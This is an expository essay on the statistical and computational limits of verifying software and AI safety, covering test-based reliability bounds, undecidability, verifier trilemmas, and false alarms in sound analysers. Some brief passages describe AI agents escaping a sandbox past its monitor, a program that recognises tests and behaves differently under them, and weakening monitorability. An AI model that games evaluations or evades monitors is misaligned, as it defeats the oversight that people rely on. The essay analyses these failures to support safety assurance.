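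*What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) applies the rule to tests in which people try to get harmful answers out of language models. If a model gives no harmful answer to 520 prompts, the bound on its rate of harmful answers is 0.57%, or about one in 174. For 2,100 prompts, the largest test suite that the paper reviews, the bound is 0.14%. If a model's true rate is one harmful answer in a thousand, a suite of 313 prompts would draw out no harmful answers 73% of the time. Getting that figure below 5% takes nearly 3,000 prompts. A company that used such a model to answer millions of prompts a day would give thousands of harmful answers daily.

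Random tests can only support the claim that a program rarely gives an overdose, which is not enough to show that it is safe. A program that gives an overdose on just one of 2⁶⁴ possible inputs would pass almost any random test.

### One failure in a billion hours

Some systems must fail extremely rarely. The best-known requirement is in civil aviation, where critical equipment must have fewer than 10⁻⁹ catastrophic failures per hour of operation. *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (Littlewood and Strigini, 1993) shows that this is less extreme than it sounds. At that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft still has about a 10% chance of at least one such failure over 30 years, and each aircraft has many critical systems.

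By the rule of three, supporting a failure rate of at most 10⁻⁹ per hour at 95% confidence takes about 3 × 10⁹ hours of operation without a failure. That is about 342,000 years for one copy of the system, or 34 years for ten thousand copies running in parallel.

Littlewood and Strigini reach a similar figure by asking how long a system is likely to go on working. They assume a constant failure rate and an observer who starts with no opinion about it. If the system has run for t₀ hours without a failure, the probability that it will run for another t hours is

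t₀ / (t₀ + t).

Setting t equal to t₀ gives a probability of one half. A system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has an even chance of lasting another thousand. To show an even chance of lasting 10⁹ hours, someone must first observe the system running for 10⁹ hours without failure.

Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, consider a stricter requirement, a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ for a whole ten-hour mission. A system that just meets it fails on average once in 10¹⁰ hours, or more than a million years. Engineers testing 10,000 copies at once would still wait an average of 114 years for the first failure. Butler and Finelli note that fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten copies.

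Testing may still be practical for a system that receives inputs rarely and that testers can run much faster than real life, because the wait depends on the number of inputs. If a system receives one input a day and each test takes a tenth of a second, the expected wait falls to about 1.3 years. A flight control system receives ten or more inputs every second, so its testers can't shorten the wait this way.

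Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, agree that faster computers let engineers simulate far more operation than they could in 1990. They think the doubt now lies in whether the simulated environment is realistic and whether the program that judges the outputs does so correctly. They also object to readers who took a fixed limit, such as one failure in 10,000 demands, from their earlier paper. The limit depends on the system and on how much testing someone can pay for.

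Fixing faults as they turn up doesn't solve the problem. Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper describes a command and control system that was repaired after each of 130 failures in testing. The total testing time was 22 times the estimated average time to the next failure early on, and 70 times by the end. The faults that cause failures most often show up first, so the remaining ones are harder to find and removing them improves reliability less. In data the paper cites on some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only about once in 5,000 years of running.

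A repair can also introduce a new fault of any severity, so strictly, every change to a program resets the count of hours without failure to zero. This is a more ordinary version of the difficulty with self-modifying systems, because the old tests stop applying to the new version even if nobody has placed a fault just beyond the testing window.

Proving part of a program correct can reduce the testing it needs. *How Often Does Your Program Fail?* (2026) calculates that testing alone needs about three billion clean runs to support a failure probability of 10⁻⁹ per run. Suppose a proof covers everything except a few unusual cases, which together make up one millionth of all runs. The program can then fail only on those cases, so the overall probability stays below 10⁻⁹ if it fails on fewer than one in a thousand of them. About 3,000 clean tests drawn from those cases are enough to show this.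 If the unproved cases make up less than a billionth of all runs, no testing is necessary. These figures assume that the tester knows how often each kind of input occurs.

### Starting from a belief

Bertolino and Strigini (1998), in *Assessing the risk due to software faults*, describe two extreme positions on critical software. The "statistical" position is that a claim of reliability has to rest on realistic testing or operation. The "perfectionist" position is to look instead for evidence that the software has no faults. Kang and Kim are close to the perfectionist position. They consider a statement assured only when someone has a proof of it, with no partial assurance, and they consider a system without a proof at best a "lucky guesser", even if it never fails.

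A Bayesian approach can combine the two. The assessor starts with a probability P that the software has no faults, based on how its developers built and checked it, and then updates on its record. Strigini and Povyakalo (2013), in *Software fault-freeness and reliability predictions*, show how to do this without pretending to know much else. If the software does have a fault, the assessor doesn't know how often it causes failures, so the method picks whatever failure probability q makes the prediction worst. After m demands without a failure, the probability of surviving k more is at least the smallest value, over all q, of

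[P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵐ⁺ᵏ] / [P + (1 − P)(1 − q)ᵐ].

The worst q is an intermediate one, because a fault with a large q would probably have caused a failure already, and a fault with a tiny q would probably not cause one in the next k demands.

Suppose P is 0.5 and the period we want to predict is as long as the one observed, so that k = m. Writing x for (1 − q)ᵐ, the expression becomes (1 + x²)/(1 + x), which has a minimum of about 0.83 when x is about 0.41. So if a fleet of cars has run for a year without a failure of this system, the chance of another such year is at least 83%, compared with 50% for Littlewood and Strigini's observer with no opinion. If P is 0.9, this lower bound rises to 97%.

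The guarantee weakens as the prediction reaches further ahead, and in the long run it falls to P. However many tests the software has passed, it may still have a fault too rare to have shown up yet. Long-term confidence therefore comes from P, which the assessor held before testing. Littlewood and Strigini argued similarly in 1993 that someone who tests for 1,000 hours and wants to claim an even chance of a million hours without failure essentially has to believe in the million hours before starting.

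It is hard to justify a value for P, the probability that a system is free of faults. An organization might point to similar products, but as Strigini and Povyakalo concede, people only know that those products worked for a long time, not that they had no faults. Even a high P may not be enough. They imagine avionics software that is 90% likely to have no catastrophic fault. That might satisfy the wording of the regulations, but hardly anyone would accept the software if such a fault, when present, caused a failure on one flight in a hundred.

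Cautious starting beliefs don't always lead to a cautious conclusion. Suppose an assessor makes the seemingly pessimistic assumption that the software is either perfect or fails on almost every demand. A few clean tests then nearly rule out the second possibility, leaving the assessor almost certain that the software is perfect. Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, solve a more general version of the worst-case problem and stress that whether a belief is conservative depends on what the assessor has observed and wants to claim.

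Assessors of self-driving cars have adapted these methods to systems that change. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a scheme by Bishop and colleagues in which a company deploys its cars in stages, so that the early risk stays small while evidence builds. Other work it covers lets an assessor carry over clean miles from before a software update by assuming that the update was an improvement, though the assessor still needs some reason to believe this.

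### When tests don't resemble use

All these calculations treat the tests as a fair sample of what the system will do in use. That can fail in several ways.

The tests may not be independent. If a tester runs a thousand inputs in batches of ten nearly identical patients, the effective number of tests is closer to a hundred, and the bound is nearer 3% than 0.3%. Salako and Muhammad report that even small departures from independence can change the results considerably. Salako and Zhao (2022), in *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments*, address this problem by including the assessor's doubts about independence in the calculation.

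Published figures often leave out the information readers need to judge this. *Limits of Statistical Assurance for Embodied and Agentic AI under Adaptive Adversaries* (2026) examines cases where AI developers reported zero or nearly zero failures. One of OpenAI's results came from repeated runs of a single task. Anthropic counted tasks, with up to 30 attempts at each, and in Google's Gemini report, the number of attempts ranged from 5 to 30 depending on the difficulty. None of these numbers can simply be used as n in the rule of three. A reported "0%" may not mean zero failures either, since it could be rounded.

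The inputs may also shift. Suppose the dosing program overdoses every child, and children are 0.2% of the hospital's patients. A thousand random tests have about a 13% chance of including no children, so the program could pass, and its true failure rate of 0.2% is within the 0.3% bound. Then the hospital opens a children's ward, one patient in five is a child, and the failure rate rises to 20%. The program hasn't changed, and the original bound was correct, but only for the old mix of patients. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that test cases have to be statistically representative of real use, and that nobody knew how to predict a program's reliability in one environment from its reliability in another.

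An attacker produces an extreme shift in the distribution of inputs. Someone who wants the program to give an overdose searches for an input that causes one and then uses it every time, rather than drawing inputs at random.

The last assumption is that a system behaves the same way in a test as it does in use. Suppose the dosing program also receives the patient's name, and the tester enters every case under the name "Test Patient". If the program outputs 50 for that name and 500 for any other, it will pass no matter how many numbers the tester draws. Random drawing defeated the construction in Theorem 9 because the builder couldn't predict the window, but this program can recognize each test as it happens. The remedy is to make tests indistinguishable from real use, which is harder when the system is good at telling them apart. A system that recognizes a test may not behave differently,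 but if it does, the rule of three bounds its failure rate only in situations it takes for tests. Developers can also monitor a system in use, but *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (UK AI Security Institute, 2026) describes pre-deployment tests which indicate that several of the properties that make monitoring possible are weakening.

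## Why a sound verifier must reject some safe systems

A verifier that reads the program isn't limited to the inputs it has tried, so it can be sound without rejecting everything. It still can't accept every safe program, because of how it covers infinitely many inputs and because of a problem about halting that Alan Turing settled in 1936.

### Covering every input with an invariant

For the original dosing program, the invariant "the dose is at most 100" was enough. Often the requirement itself won't do as an invariant, and the verifier has to find a stronger statement. Suppose another version of the program keeps track of how much of the 100 mg allowance is left:

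1. Set dose to 0 and left to 100.
2. Repeat as many times as the input number: if left isn't 0, add 1 to dose and subtract 1 from left.
3. Output dose.

"The dose is at most 100" is still true at the start and still rules out a violation, but the steps no longer preserve it. If dose were 100 and left were 5, the next repetition would make the dose 101. The program never reaches that state, but a verifier that checks one step at a time cannot establish this.

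The statement "dose + left = 100, and left is not negative" does everything an invariant must:

- **Start:** 0 + 100 = 100.
- **Step:** A repetition either changes nothing or moves 1 from left to dose, so the sum stays the same. It subtracts only when left is at least 1, so left never becomes negative.
- **Exclusion:** The dose equals 100 − left, which is at most 100.

The statement holds throughout every run on every input, by induction on the number of steps. Each check concerns one state or one step, so a finite amount of work covers infinitely many runs.

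A verifier that tried only the first invariant would reject this safe program. A better verifier would find the second invariant and accept it. Improving a sound verifier can therefore remove some false rejections, but even the improved verifier must reject some safe programs.

### The halting problem in disguise

The halting problem is to work out, from a machine's description, whether the machine will ever stop. Turing proved that no program can do this for every machine.

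Now suppose that V is a verifier for the dosing requirement that always answers and is both sound and complete. To find out whether some machine M ever halts, we write this program, D:

1. Ignore the input and run M.
2. If M halts, output 500.

If M halts, D outputs 500 on every input and is unsafe. If M runs forever, D never outputs anything, so it never outputs more than 100 and is safe. V accepts D exactly when M never halts, and we don't have to run D, only give it to V. V would then solve the halting problem, which is impossible, so no verifier that always answers is both sound and complete.

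*Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025) describes a more direct construction, in which a program runs the verifier on its own text and then does the opposite of what the verdict predicts. This is possible because programs can reproduce their own text, by a well-known trick. Let C be a program that outputs 500 if V accepts C and 0 if V rejects C. Whichever verdict V returns on C is wrong. If V is sound, the wrong verdict has to be a rejection, so C outputs 0 for every patient and is safe. Anyone who knows that V is sound can work this out, but V can't accept C.

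The program D is safe only when it hangs, so perhaps the trouble comes from programs that never finish. The following program, E, shows that it doesn't:

1. Run M for as many steps as the input number.
2. If M has halted by then, output 500. Otherwise output 50.

E finishes on every input, and it is safe exactly when M never halts. *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the same paper, claims that if we can decide whether a system halts, we can also decide its other properties. This is true if every input has a fixed length of L bits, since a verifier can then try all 2ᴸ inputs and wait for each run to end, but E is a counterexample if the input can be any number.

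### Infinitely many false rejections

A sound verifier V that always returns a verdict must falsely reject infinitely many safe programs, so no finite list of exceptions can correct them all. Suppose V falsely rejected only finitely many. We could put those programs in a table and build V′, which accepts anything in the table and otherwise returns V's verdict. V′ would always return a verdict and be both sound and complete, which is impossible. The argument requires only that the table exists, even if nobody knows what is in it.

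Unlimited time doesn't help either. Suppose V may run forever on unsafe programs but eventually accepts every safe one. We could run a search for violations alongside V, trying more and more inputs for more and more steps. If the program is safe, V eventually accepts it, and if it is unsafe, the search eventually finds a violation. Together they would correctly decide whether any program is safe, which again is impossible. The search alone can eventually catch every unsafe program, but no sound verifier can eventually accept every safe one.

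A verifier that searches all the proofs in some sound formal system is a V of this sort, so some safe programs have no proof in that system. Kang and Kim prove that an AI model that suggests promising candidates can't remove this limitation. The model changes the order in which the verifier receives candidates, but a search that stops when its budget runs out still gives up on infinitely many problems that have a solution. Their proof assumes only that some program computes the model's suggestions, so it also covers future models. A better model does find more of the solutions within a given budget, which may be all that matters to someone waiting for a proof.

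A sound verifier must reject infinitely many safe systems, but the theorem doesn't show that these are most safe systems, or that they include any a hospital would want. It also doesn't give a rate of false rejection, which can only be measured on real programs.

### Rice's theorem

Henry Gordon Rice generalized the result in 1953 to properties that depend only on which output a program gives for each input. If some programs have such a property and others lack it, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has the property.

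The proof reuses D with a different second line. If a program that never outputs anything lacks the property, let q be a program that has it. Given a machine M, we write a program that runs M and, if M halts, runs q on its own input. This program has the property exactly when M halts. If a program that never outputs anything has the property, as it does for the dosing requirement, we instead choose a q that lacks it.

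The theorem covers only some properties of programs. A verifier can still check whether a program has at most 100 instructions by counting them in the program's text. Whether the program outputs 0 on input 0 falls under the theorem, because a program that hasn't output anything yet may still output 0 later. If the property is instead that it outputs 0 within a million steps, the theorem no longer applies, and a verifier can settle the question by running the program for that long.

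The theorem also doesn't cover what happens inside a run. Melo and colleagues list "Does this neural network-based AI ever reach a certain internal state?" among its applications, but two programs can give identical outputs while only one reaches the state. Such questions are often undecidable too, though each needs its own argument. Kang and Kim's argument for sandbox escape uses the halting problem. They assume that some program Q escapes, and that simulating a machine M before starting Q neither causes an escape nor prevents the later one. Then a program that simulates M and then starts Q escapes exactly when M halts.

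### Adding a time limit

Turing's and Rice's theorems don't strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is finite, but checking every state would take far too long. Two papers from 2026 express this as a trilemma: no verifier can be sound, complete and *tractable* at once. A tractable verifier's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the system's size, such as n² or n³.

*No Certificate for Alignment* (Agarwal, 2026) derives the trilemma from two theorems. The first concerns feedforward neural networks, which pass their input once through a fixed series of layers. Deciding whether such a network can violate even a simple linear requirement is NP-complete, which puts it among the hardest problems whose solutions are quick to check. A solution here is an input that causes a violation. Nobody has proved that P ≠ NP, but if it is true, meaning that some problems with quickly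 checked solutions cannot be solved quickly, then no tractable verifier gets every network right.

Agarwal's second theorem is meant to be independent of the first. It applies the earlier argument about observation windows to tractable verifiers, because they can test only a limited number of inputs. The example is a family of classifiers, each of which outputs 1 for inputs above a threshold θ and 0 for the rest. A classifier counts as aligned if θ is at most 0.05. The classifiers with θ = 0.04 and θ = 0.06 differ only on inputs between those two numbers, so a verifier that tests no inputs in that range must accept both or reject both.

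The argument works only against black-box verifiers. A verifier that reads the classifier can simply compare θ with 0.05. Even a black-box verifier could do almost as well by testing the input 0.05, for which the classifier outputs 1 exactly when θ is below 0.05. Agarwal also claims that the second barrier would remain if P equaled NP, but it wouldn't for verifiers that read the system, because they could then check all the networks in the first theorem in polynomial time. For such verifiers, the trilemma rests on the first theorem alone.

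Gumbau Mezquita reaches the same trilemma by showing that checking some requirements in a fixed finite environment is at least as hard as any problem in PSPACE. This is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes. If P ≠ PSPACE, no tractable verifier is both sound and complete for those requirements. P ≠ PSPACE is also unproved, but it is a safer assumption than Agarwal's because it follows from P ≠ NP.

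He goes further and writes that, if P ≠ PSPACE, no sub-exponential method exists for some of these requirements. That doesn't follow, because P ≠ PSPACE rules out only polynomial running times, such as n³. A method that took 2 to the power √n steps would be slower than polynomial but still sub-exponential.

Until recently, the *Exponential Time Hypothesis* could have filled the gap. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false for n variables satisfies a list of conditions on three variables each. According to the hypothesis, there is a constant c > 0 such that every method needs at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. Requirements as expressive as Gumbau Mezquita's can encode 3-SAT, so they would have inherited this bound. In October 2026 OpenAI refuted the hypothesis, with a proof that the proof assistant Lean has checked. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation*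 (2026) gives the new algorithm's running time as roughly

2 to the power O(n · log log n / √(log n)).

The factor after n shrinks towards zero as n grows, so the running time eventually falls below 2ᶜⁿ for every c. The algorithm doesn't by itself speed up all PSPACE problems, and some of them may well need exponential time, but anyone claiming that they do now has to assume it directly. The trilemma still holds because it depends only on the weaker conclusion that no polynomial method exists.

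These results all describe the worst case for very large systems, which can differ greatly from what engineers see in practice. Szeider calculates in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that the new 3-SAT algorithm amounts to trying every possibility for any input with fewer than 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses. No computer could store an input that reaches that size. In Computational Complexity's *Another Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will ever beat the method that practical solvers already use. That method may need exponential time in the worst case, but according to Tegmark and Omohundro's *Provably safe systems* (2023), solvers of this general type were routinely checking chip designs by 2000.

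A verifier can meet any two of the three goals. Agarwal cites solvers such as Reluplex and Marabou, which are sound and complete for linear requirements on neural networks but can take exponential time. Tools that compute guaranteed ranges for a network's outputs are sound and fast, but they fail to certify some safe networks. For a complete and fast verifier, Agarwal suggests accepting every system that scores above a threshold on some proxy for good behaviour. This is complete only if we redefine "safe" as "scores above the threshold", because a proxy can reject systems that meet the real requirement as well as accept systems that don't. Agarwal also mentions accepting every system, which is a less useful example but is both complete and fast.

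### An argument from complexity

Hasan (2026), in *Incompleteness of AI Safety Verification via Kolmogorov Complexity*, looks for a limit on verification that doesn't depend on computing time. The paper considers single interactions instead of whole programs, and records each as a string x containing an input, the system's output and a policy. The string is compliant if the output satisfies the policy. The *Kolmogorov complexity* K(x) is the length of the shortest program that prints x. It is low for a million zeros and almost certainly high for the results of a million coin tosses.

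Hasan's theorem is that, for any sound formal system and every large enough n, the system can't prove any statement of the form "x is compliant and K(x) > n". The proof goes like this:

1. Suppose the system does prove such a statement for some large n.
2. Write a program that goes through all the system's proofs in order, stops at the first one that proves a statement of this form, and prints the x it mentions.
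3. This program consists of a fixed part plus the number n, which takes about log n bits to write down. So K(x) is at most a constant plus a multiple of log n.
4. For large n that is less than n. But the system is sound, so K(x) really is greater than n, which is a contradiction.

The proof is correct, but it doesn't depend on compliance. Gregory Chaitin showed in 1974 that "K(x) > n" is unprovable on its own once n is large enough, so a statement that combines it with another claim is unprovable too.

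Hasan concludes from the theorem that no such system can certify all the compliant instances above any fixed complexity. This doesn't follow, because certifying that x is compliant doesn't require proving that x is complex. For example, if the policy is "the first output bit is 0", then with a straightforward encoding a fixed fraction of all strings comply, as Hasan assumes for policies, and many of these strings are extremely complex. A verifier can certify every compliant string by checking one bit.

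High complexity doesn't prevent us from proving whole programs safe either. Adding a comment of a billion random characters to the dosing program makes its complexity enormous, but the same invariant still proves it safe. When a property is undecidable, as safety on every input is, some true cases have no proof. Most of those cases are complex, because only finitely many strings have a complexity below any given bound, but it is the halting problem that makes them unprovable.

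Hasan recommends that each output carry its own proof of compliance. That may be good engineering, but it would not solve the problem if his corollary were true, because an instance with no proof in the formal system could not carry one.

### Systems that rewrite themselves

Gumbau Mezquita's Theorem 7 extends Rice's theorem to systems that modify themselves. An update rule Φ turns each program into its next version, and he asks whether the program's safety status will stay the same. The theorem has three conditions:

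- What the new version computes depends only on what the old one computed.
- A program that never outputs anything is unsafe, and remains unsafe after the update.
- At least one safe program becomes unsafe.

Under these conditions, no algorithm can decide for every program whether it will keep its status under the update Φ. Keeping its status is a property of what the program computes. The silent program has this property and the program that becomes unsafe lacks it, so Rice's theorem applies.

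In Corollary 4, he makes the stronger claim that even when we know the current version is safe, no algorithm can decide whether the next one will be. His own example contradicts this. In it, a program is safe if it gives an output on every input, and the update deletes its outputs on all inputs except 0. The update makes every safe program unsafe, so if we know the current version is safe, we also know that the next one won't be. The undecidability in this example comes entirely from programs whose present status is unknown.

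For other updates the corollary's conclusion is correct. Suppose the update adds 100 to every dose, and consider a program that runs a machine M for as many steps as the input number, then outputs 1 if M has halted and 0 if it hasn't. The program is clearly safe now. After the update it outputs 101 or 100, so the new version is safe exactly when M never halts. (The dosing requirement counts silent programs as safe, so Theorem 7 doesn't cover this case, but the halting problem settles it directly.)

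Some self-modifying systems can have a lasting certificate even though they never stop changing what they compute. If each update replaces every dose d with 100 − d, for example, a safe program can change its doses at every update forever without any dose exceeding 100. Gumbau Mezquita's general conclusion that a lasting certificate requires the system to have stopped changing what it computes is therefore too strong. He allows for such cases when he notes that restricting the permitted updates can avoid Theorem 7 but leaves the system less able to improve itself.

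Another reply, which works for unrestricted updates, is to check each new version before it runs. The hospital keeps using the current program while a sound verifier examines the proposed replacement, and switches only if the verifier accepts it. Gumbau Mezquita discusses this kind of re-checking but objects that a chain of certificates, one per version, never amounts to a certificate for the future. Under this switching rule it does, because "the version now running is safe" is an invariant. The invariant holds at the start if someone has proved the first version safe, and every switch preserves it because the verifier is sound, so nobody needs to predict the later versions.

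The rule must also prevent updates from altering the verifier or bypassing the switch. A system that may replace its own verifier faces the limits set by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem. In the example with M, the verifier will refuse a safe update for infinitely many machines M that never halt. Checking also takes time. Gumbau Mezquita describes the system as stopping during the check, but if the old version can keep running, the hospital only has to wait for the improvement. The danger he identifies arises when the new version starts before the check is finished.

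### Building systems to be provable

A verifier faces the halting problem only if it must handle arbitrary programs. Engineers can instead stick to designs that they know how to prove safe. Kang and Kim argue that undecidability does not prevent particular programs from being proved safe, and they recommend designing systems so that they can be proved safe before deployment. Melo and colleagues likewise stress that their result concerns an "arbitrary" AI. They propose starting from components that provably have the desired property and combining them only by operations that preserve it, which yields infinitely many systems guaranteed to have that property.

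They also suggest passing every output through a judge, a program that decides whether the output is acceptable. If it isn't, the system returns some acceptable output instead. For the dosing program, the judge could be one last line: "if dose is above 100, output 100 instead". The verifier only has to check that every output passes through this line. It doesn't need to analyze the rest of the program, which could be a neural network. But the check has to cover every route out of the system. Kang and Kim point out that in the July 2026 breach, the agents left the sandbox by a route that its monitor didn't cover.

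A verifier that accepts only programs ending in this line is sound and very fast. It also rejects infinitely many safe programs, including the one above that keeps track of the allowance. But the programmer can add the line to that program without changing any doses, because the program never exceeds 100. The same is true of every safe program, so the false rejections require a little rewriting and computing time from the hospital but don't rule out any safe behaviour.

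This only works when a program can judge each output separately and knows an acceptable substitute. Suppose the hospital also requires the program to give a dose for every input. Let V be a sound verifier for this combined requirement that always answers and accepts infinitely many programs, and list those programs as p₀, p₁, p₂ and so on. Now consider a program that does the following on input n:

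1. Find pₙ in the list and run it on n.
2. If the result is 100, output 0. Otherwise output the result plus 1.

Every pₙ finishes with a dose of at most 100, so the new program does too and meets the requirement. But it differs from each accepted program pₙ on input n, so V accepts no program that behaves this way, however it is written. The hospital could force every program to stop after a fixed number of steps and output a default dose, but then it would lose any computation that needs more steps.

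A judge also takes time to run, and its substitute outputs may make the system less accurate. If the dosing program calculates 500 mg for a patient, something has probably gone wrong, and the substitute dose of 100 mg may be wrong as well. Melo and colleagues, who note both drawbacks, consider the main difficulty to be defining the judge. It is easy to write down a limit of 100 mg, but not a test for whether an AI system's advice is harmful.

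*Proof-carrying code*, which George Necula proposed in the 1990s, suits requirements that need a proof. The developer supplies the program with a proof that it meets the specification, and the user runs a simple checker on the proof. This leaves finding the proof to the developer, who is most likely to know why the program is safe. If the checker rejects a safe program because the proof has a gap, the developer can repair the proof or redesign the program.

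Tegmark and Omohundro want to extend this to advanced AI, with hardware that runs only code with a valid proof. They acknowledge the "gargantuan effort" that went into seL4, a small operating-system core with a formal proof. They expect that powerful systems of this kind will generally not be neural networks, because the inner workings of language models look too messy to verify. Instead, neural networks would discover useful algorithms, and AI would turn these into ordinary code with proofs. Any ability that nobody manages to extract from a network in this form would have to be given up, even if the network was safe.

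Writing proofs is quickly getting easier. Tegmark and Omohundro predicted in 2023 that AI would soon take over much of this work. In 2022, Fortnow expected that AI was a long way from even checking his informal proofs, but he now observes that models find the proofs themselves. As proofs get easier to write, verifiers reject fewer safe programs because proving them safe was too much work for their developers. Easier proofs don't help with a safe program that has no proof in the checker's formal system, and someone still has to decide what the specification should require.

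## How sound analyses reject safe programs and networks in practice

Most false rejections that engineers meet come from over-approximation, rather than from the kind of contrived programs used to prove that a sound verifier must reject some safe programs. To cover every run in a reasonable time, a sound analyser usually checks a simpler model that includes everything the system can do, along with some things it can't. If one of these extra behaviours breaks the requirement, the analyser may reject a safe system.

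### Two small examples

Many programmers use an over-approximation every day in the form of a type checker. A type checker works out what kind of value each expression has, and rejects programs that might, for example, add a number to a word. Consider this version of the dosing program:

1. If 1 = 2, set dose to the word "none". Otherwise set dose to 50.
2. Output dose + 1.

The program always outputs 51. The branch that would add 1 to a word never runs, because its condition, 1 = 2, is false. A typical type checker rejects the program anyway, because it assumes that either branch may run and requires both to produce a number. Its designers could make an exception for 1 = 2, but a condition can be any computation, including one that depends on whether some machine ever halts, and treating all conditions alike is simpler and faster. The programmer can easily fix this false rejection by deleting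 the dead branch.

Interval analysis keeps a lowest and a highest possible value for each variable. Its rule for subtraction is

[a, b] − [c, d] = [a − d, b − c].

Suppose x lies between 0 and 1 and a program outputs x − x. The output is always 0, but the rule gives [0, 1] − [0, 1] = [−1, 1]. If the requirement is that the output never be negative, the analyser rejects the program. The rule is exactly right for two separate inputs, since the first could be 0 and the second 1, giving −1. Here the range is too wide because the intervals don't record that both numbers are the same x.

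### Buying precision back

One remedy is a *relational domain*, which records facts that link variables. In the version of the dosing program that tracks the remaining allowance, the proof needed the fact that dose + left = 100. Intervals can't express this, but *octagons* can because they keep an upper and a lower bound on the sum and the difference of every pair of variables. Octagons take more memory and time than intervals. For 10,000 variables, intervals take 20,000 numbers, while octagons take about 200 million.

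Another remedy is to split the analysis into cases. Black and Walia (2020), in *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*, give the example of a program that reads a whole number x and, if x isn't 0, computes 1776/x. No single interval can exclude only 0, so an analyser that uses one interval for x keeps 0 in the range and reports a possible division by zero. Analysing negative and positive values separately removes the false alarm.

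However, the number of cases grows quickly with the number of inputs. Splitting the ranges of three inputs into 100 pieces each already gives a million cases. AbsInt, which sells the analyser Astrée, points out that control programs can have thousands of true-or-false variables, so an analyser can't try every combination. Splitting may also not be precise enough. If we cut the range of x into 100 equal pieces, interval analysis bounds x − x between −0.01 and 0.01. This is good enough if the requirement tolerates an error of 0.01, but no number of pieces will prove that the output is never negative.

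An analyser can also use its own false alarms to become more precise, a method called counterexample-guided refinement. Suppose it reports that the allowance program could go from a dose of 100 with 5 left to a dose of 101. It then searches for a run that reaches a dose of 100 with 5 left. No run does, because the two numbers always add up to 100, which is the fact the analysis was missing. Each round of refinement makes the analysis more precise but usually slower, and for some safe programs the rounds never end.

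### Astrée at Airbus

Astrée is a sound analyser for C programs that looks for run-time errors, such as divisions by zero, reads outside an array and numbers too large for their variables. In *Experimental Assessment of Astrée on Safety-Critical Avionics Software*, Souyris and Delmas describe how Airbus used it on a control program with about 200,000 lines and more than 10,000 global variables. Each analysis of the whole program took about six hours.

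The first one produced 467 alarms. Adjusting general settings, such as how many repetitions of a loop Astrée examines individually, reduced this to 327. Many of the rest came from a function that divides by the difference between two neighbouring entries in a table. In the case the engineers examined, neighbouring entries always differed by more than 1, so the division was safe. But Astrée tracked the position in the table only as a range, so it calculated overlapping ranges for the two entries and concluded that their difference could be zero, much as with x − x. The engineers then set Astrée to analyse each position separately, which removed these alarms and many others in code that used the function's results, leaving 11.

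If an alarm disappears when a sound analysis becomes more precise, the alarm was false. So at least 456 of the original 467 alarms, or 98%, were false. One of the remaining 11 was genuine. The program stored a number too large for its variable, and the C standard leaves the result up to the compiler. Most compilers would probably have done what the programmer wanted.

Nearly all the alarms were false, but there were only about two per thousand lines of code. Still, even one false alarm leaves the program as a whole unproven until the alarm is eliminated or someone shows that it is false. Souyris and Delmas therefore insist on investigating every alarm.

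Another reason to check each alarm carefully is that after Astrée reports an error, it assumes that any run with that error stops there. If X is between 0 and 10, it reports a possible division by zero at Y = 1/X but not at Z = 1/X on the next line, because only runs in which X isn't 0 get that far. An engineer who wrongly dismisses the first alarm therefore gets no warning about the second division.

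Airbus eventually eliminated the false alarms, and the engineer who did it was not an expert on Astrée. The tool had first reached zero false alarms on the main flight control software of the Airbus A340, according to *The Astrée Static Analyzer*, a page from ENS, the Paris university where researchers developed it. The paper *AstréeA* argues that the results at Airbus disprove the view that sound analysers are too imprecise to be useful.

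They do disprove it for the kind of program that Astrée was built for. These programs have simple loops and a fixed schedule, and Astrée's developers added a special domain for their digital filters, which had caused many false alarms. Other programs are harder to analyse. A later analyser, AstréeA, handles avionics software whose tasks don't run in a fixed order. After four years of work, it could analyse a program of 1.6 million lines, but "with many alarms", according to *INS*, a project page from the French research agency ANR.

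Black and Walia tested Astrée for NIST on small programs with planted bugs. Astrée found all 18,954 bugs they counted, and they processed 36,316 alarms in total. Some of the extra alarms were knock-on effects of a planted bug, others pointed to real errors missing from the list of known bugs, and some were false. For example, Astrée wrongly reported that programs were reading array elements they had never filled, because by default it didn't follow the filling loop for enough repetitions. A different setting fixed this. Black and Walia spent three or four full days learning to get useful results from the tools they tested.

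### What developers do with false alarms

*Reducing False Positives in Static Bug Detection with LLMs* (2026) studies how developers in industry handle alarms from analysers that look for bugs without running the program. These tools aren't necessarily sound, but their designers preferred false alarms to missed bugs, and more than 90% of the alarms were false. Developers inspected every alarm by hand, and a different reviewer then checked the ones they had dismissed. A false alarm took 10 to 20 minutes on average. At that rate, if 270 of 300 alarms were false, those 270 would take 45 to 90 hours.

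The second reviewer is there because someone who has just dismissed nine false alarms may not look very hard at the tenth. Too many false rejections can therefore lead people to accept an unsafe program, even when the analyser is sound. Programmers may also stop using the tool, as Meyer warned.

### What a robustness certificate states

Neural networks raise the same problem on a larger scale. Researchers often study networks that classify images, because a change too small for a person to notice can make such a network give the wrong label. A *robustness certificate* states that this can't happen near one particular image. If the image is x, its correct label is y and the permitted change is ε, the certificate states:

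for every image x′ in which each colour value differs from x by at most ε, the network labels x′ as y.

CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs, has 3,072 colour values per image. On the usual scale from 0 to 255, ε = 8/255 means each value can rise or fall by up to 8. Each photograph therefore has up to 17³⁰⁷² altered versions, a number with about 3,780 digits, so testing them all is impossible.

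The certificate covers only this photograph and this kind of change, not rotations of the photograph or other photographs of the same object.

### How bounds loosen from layer to layer

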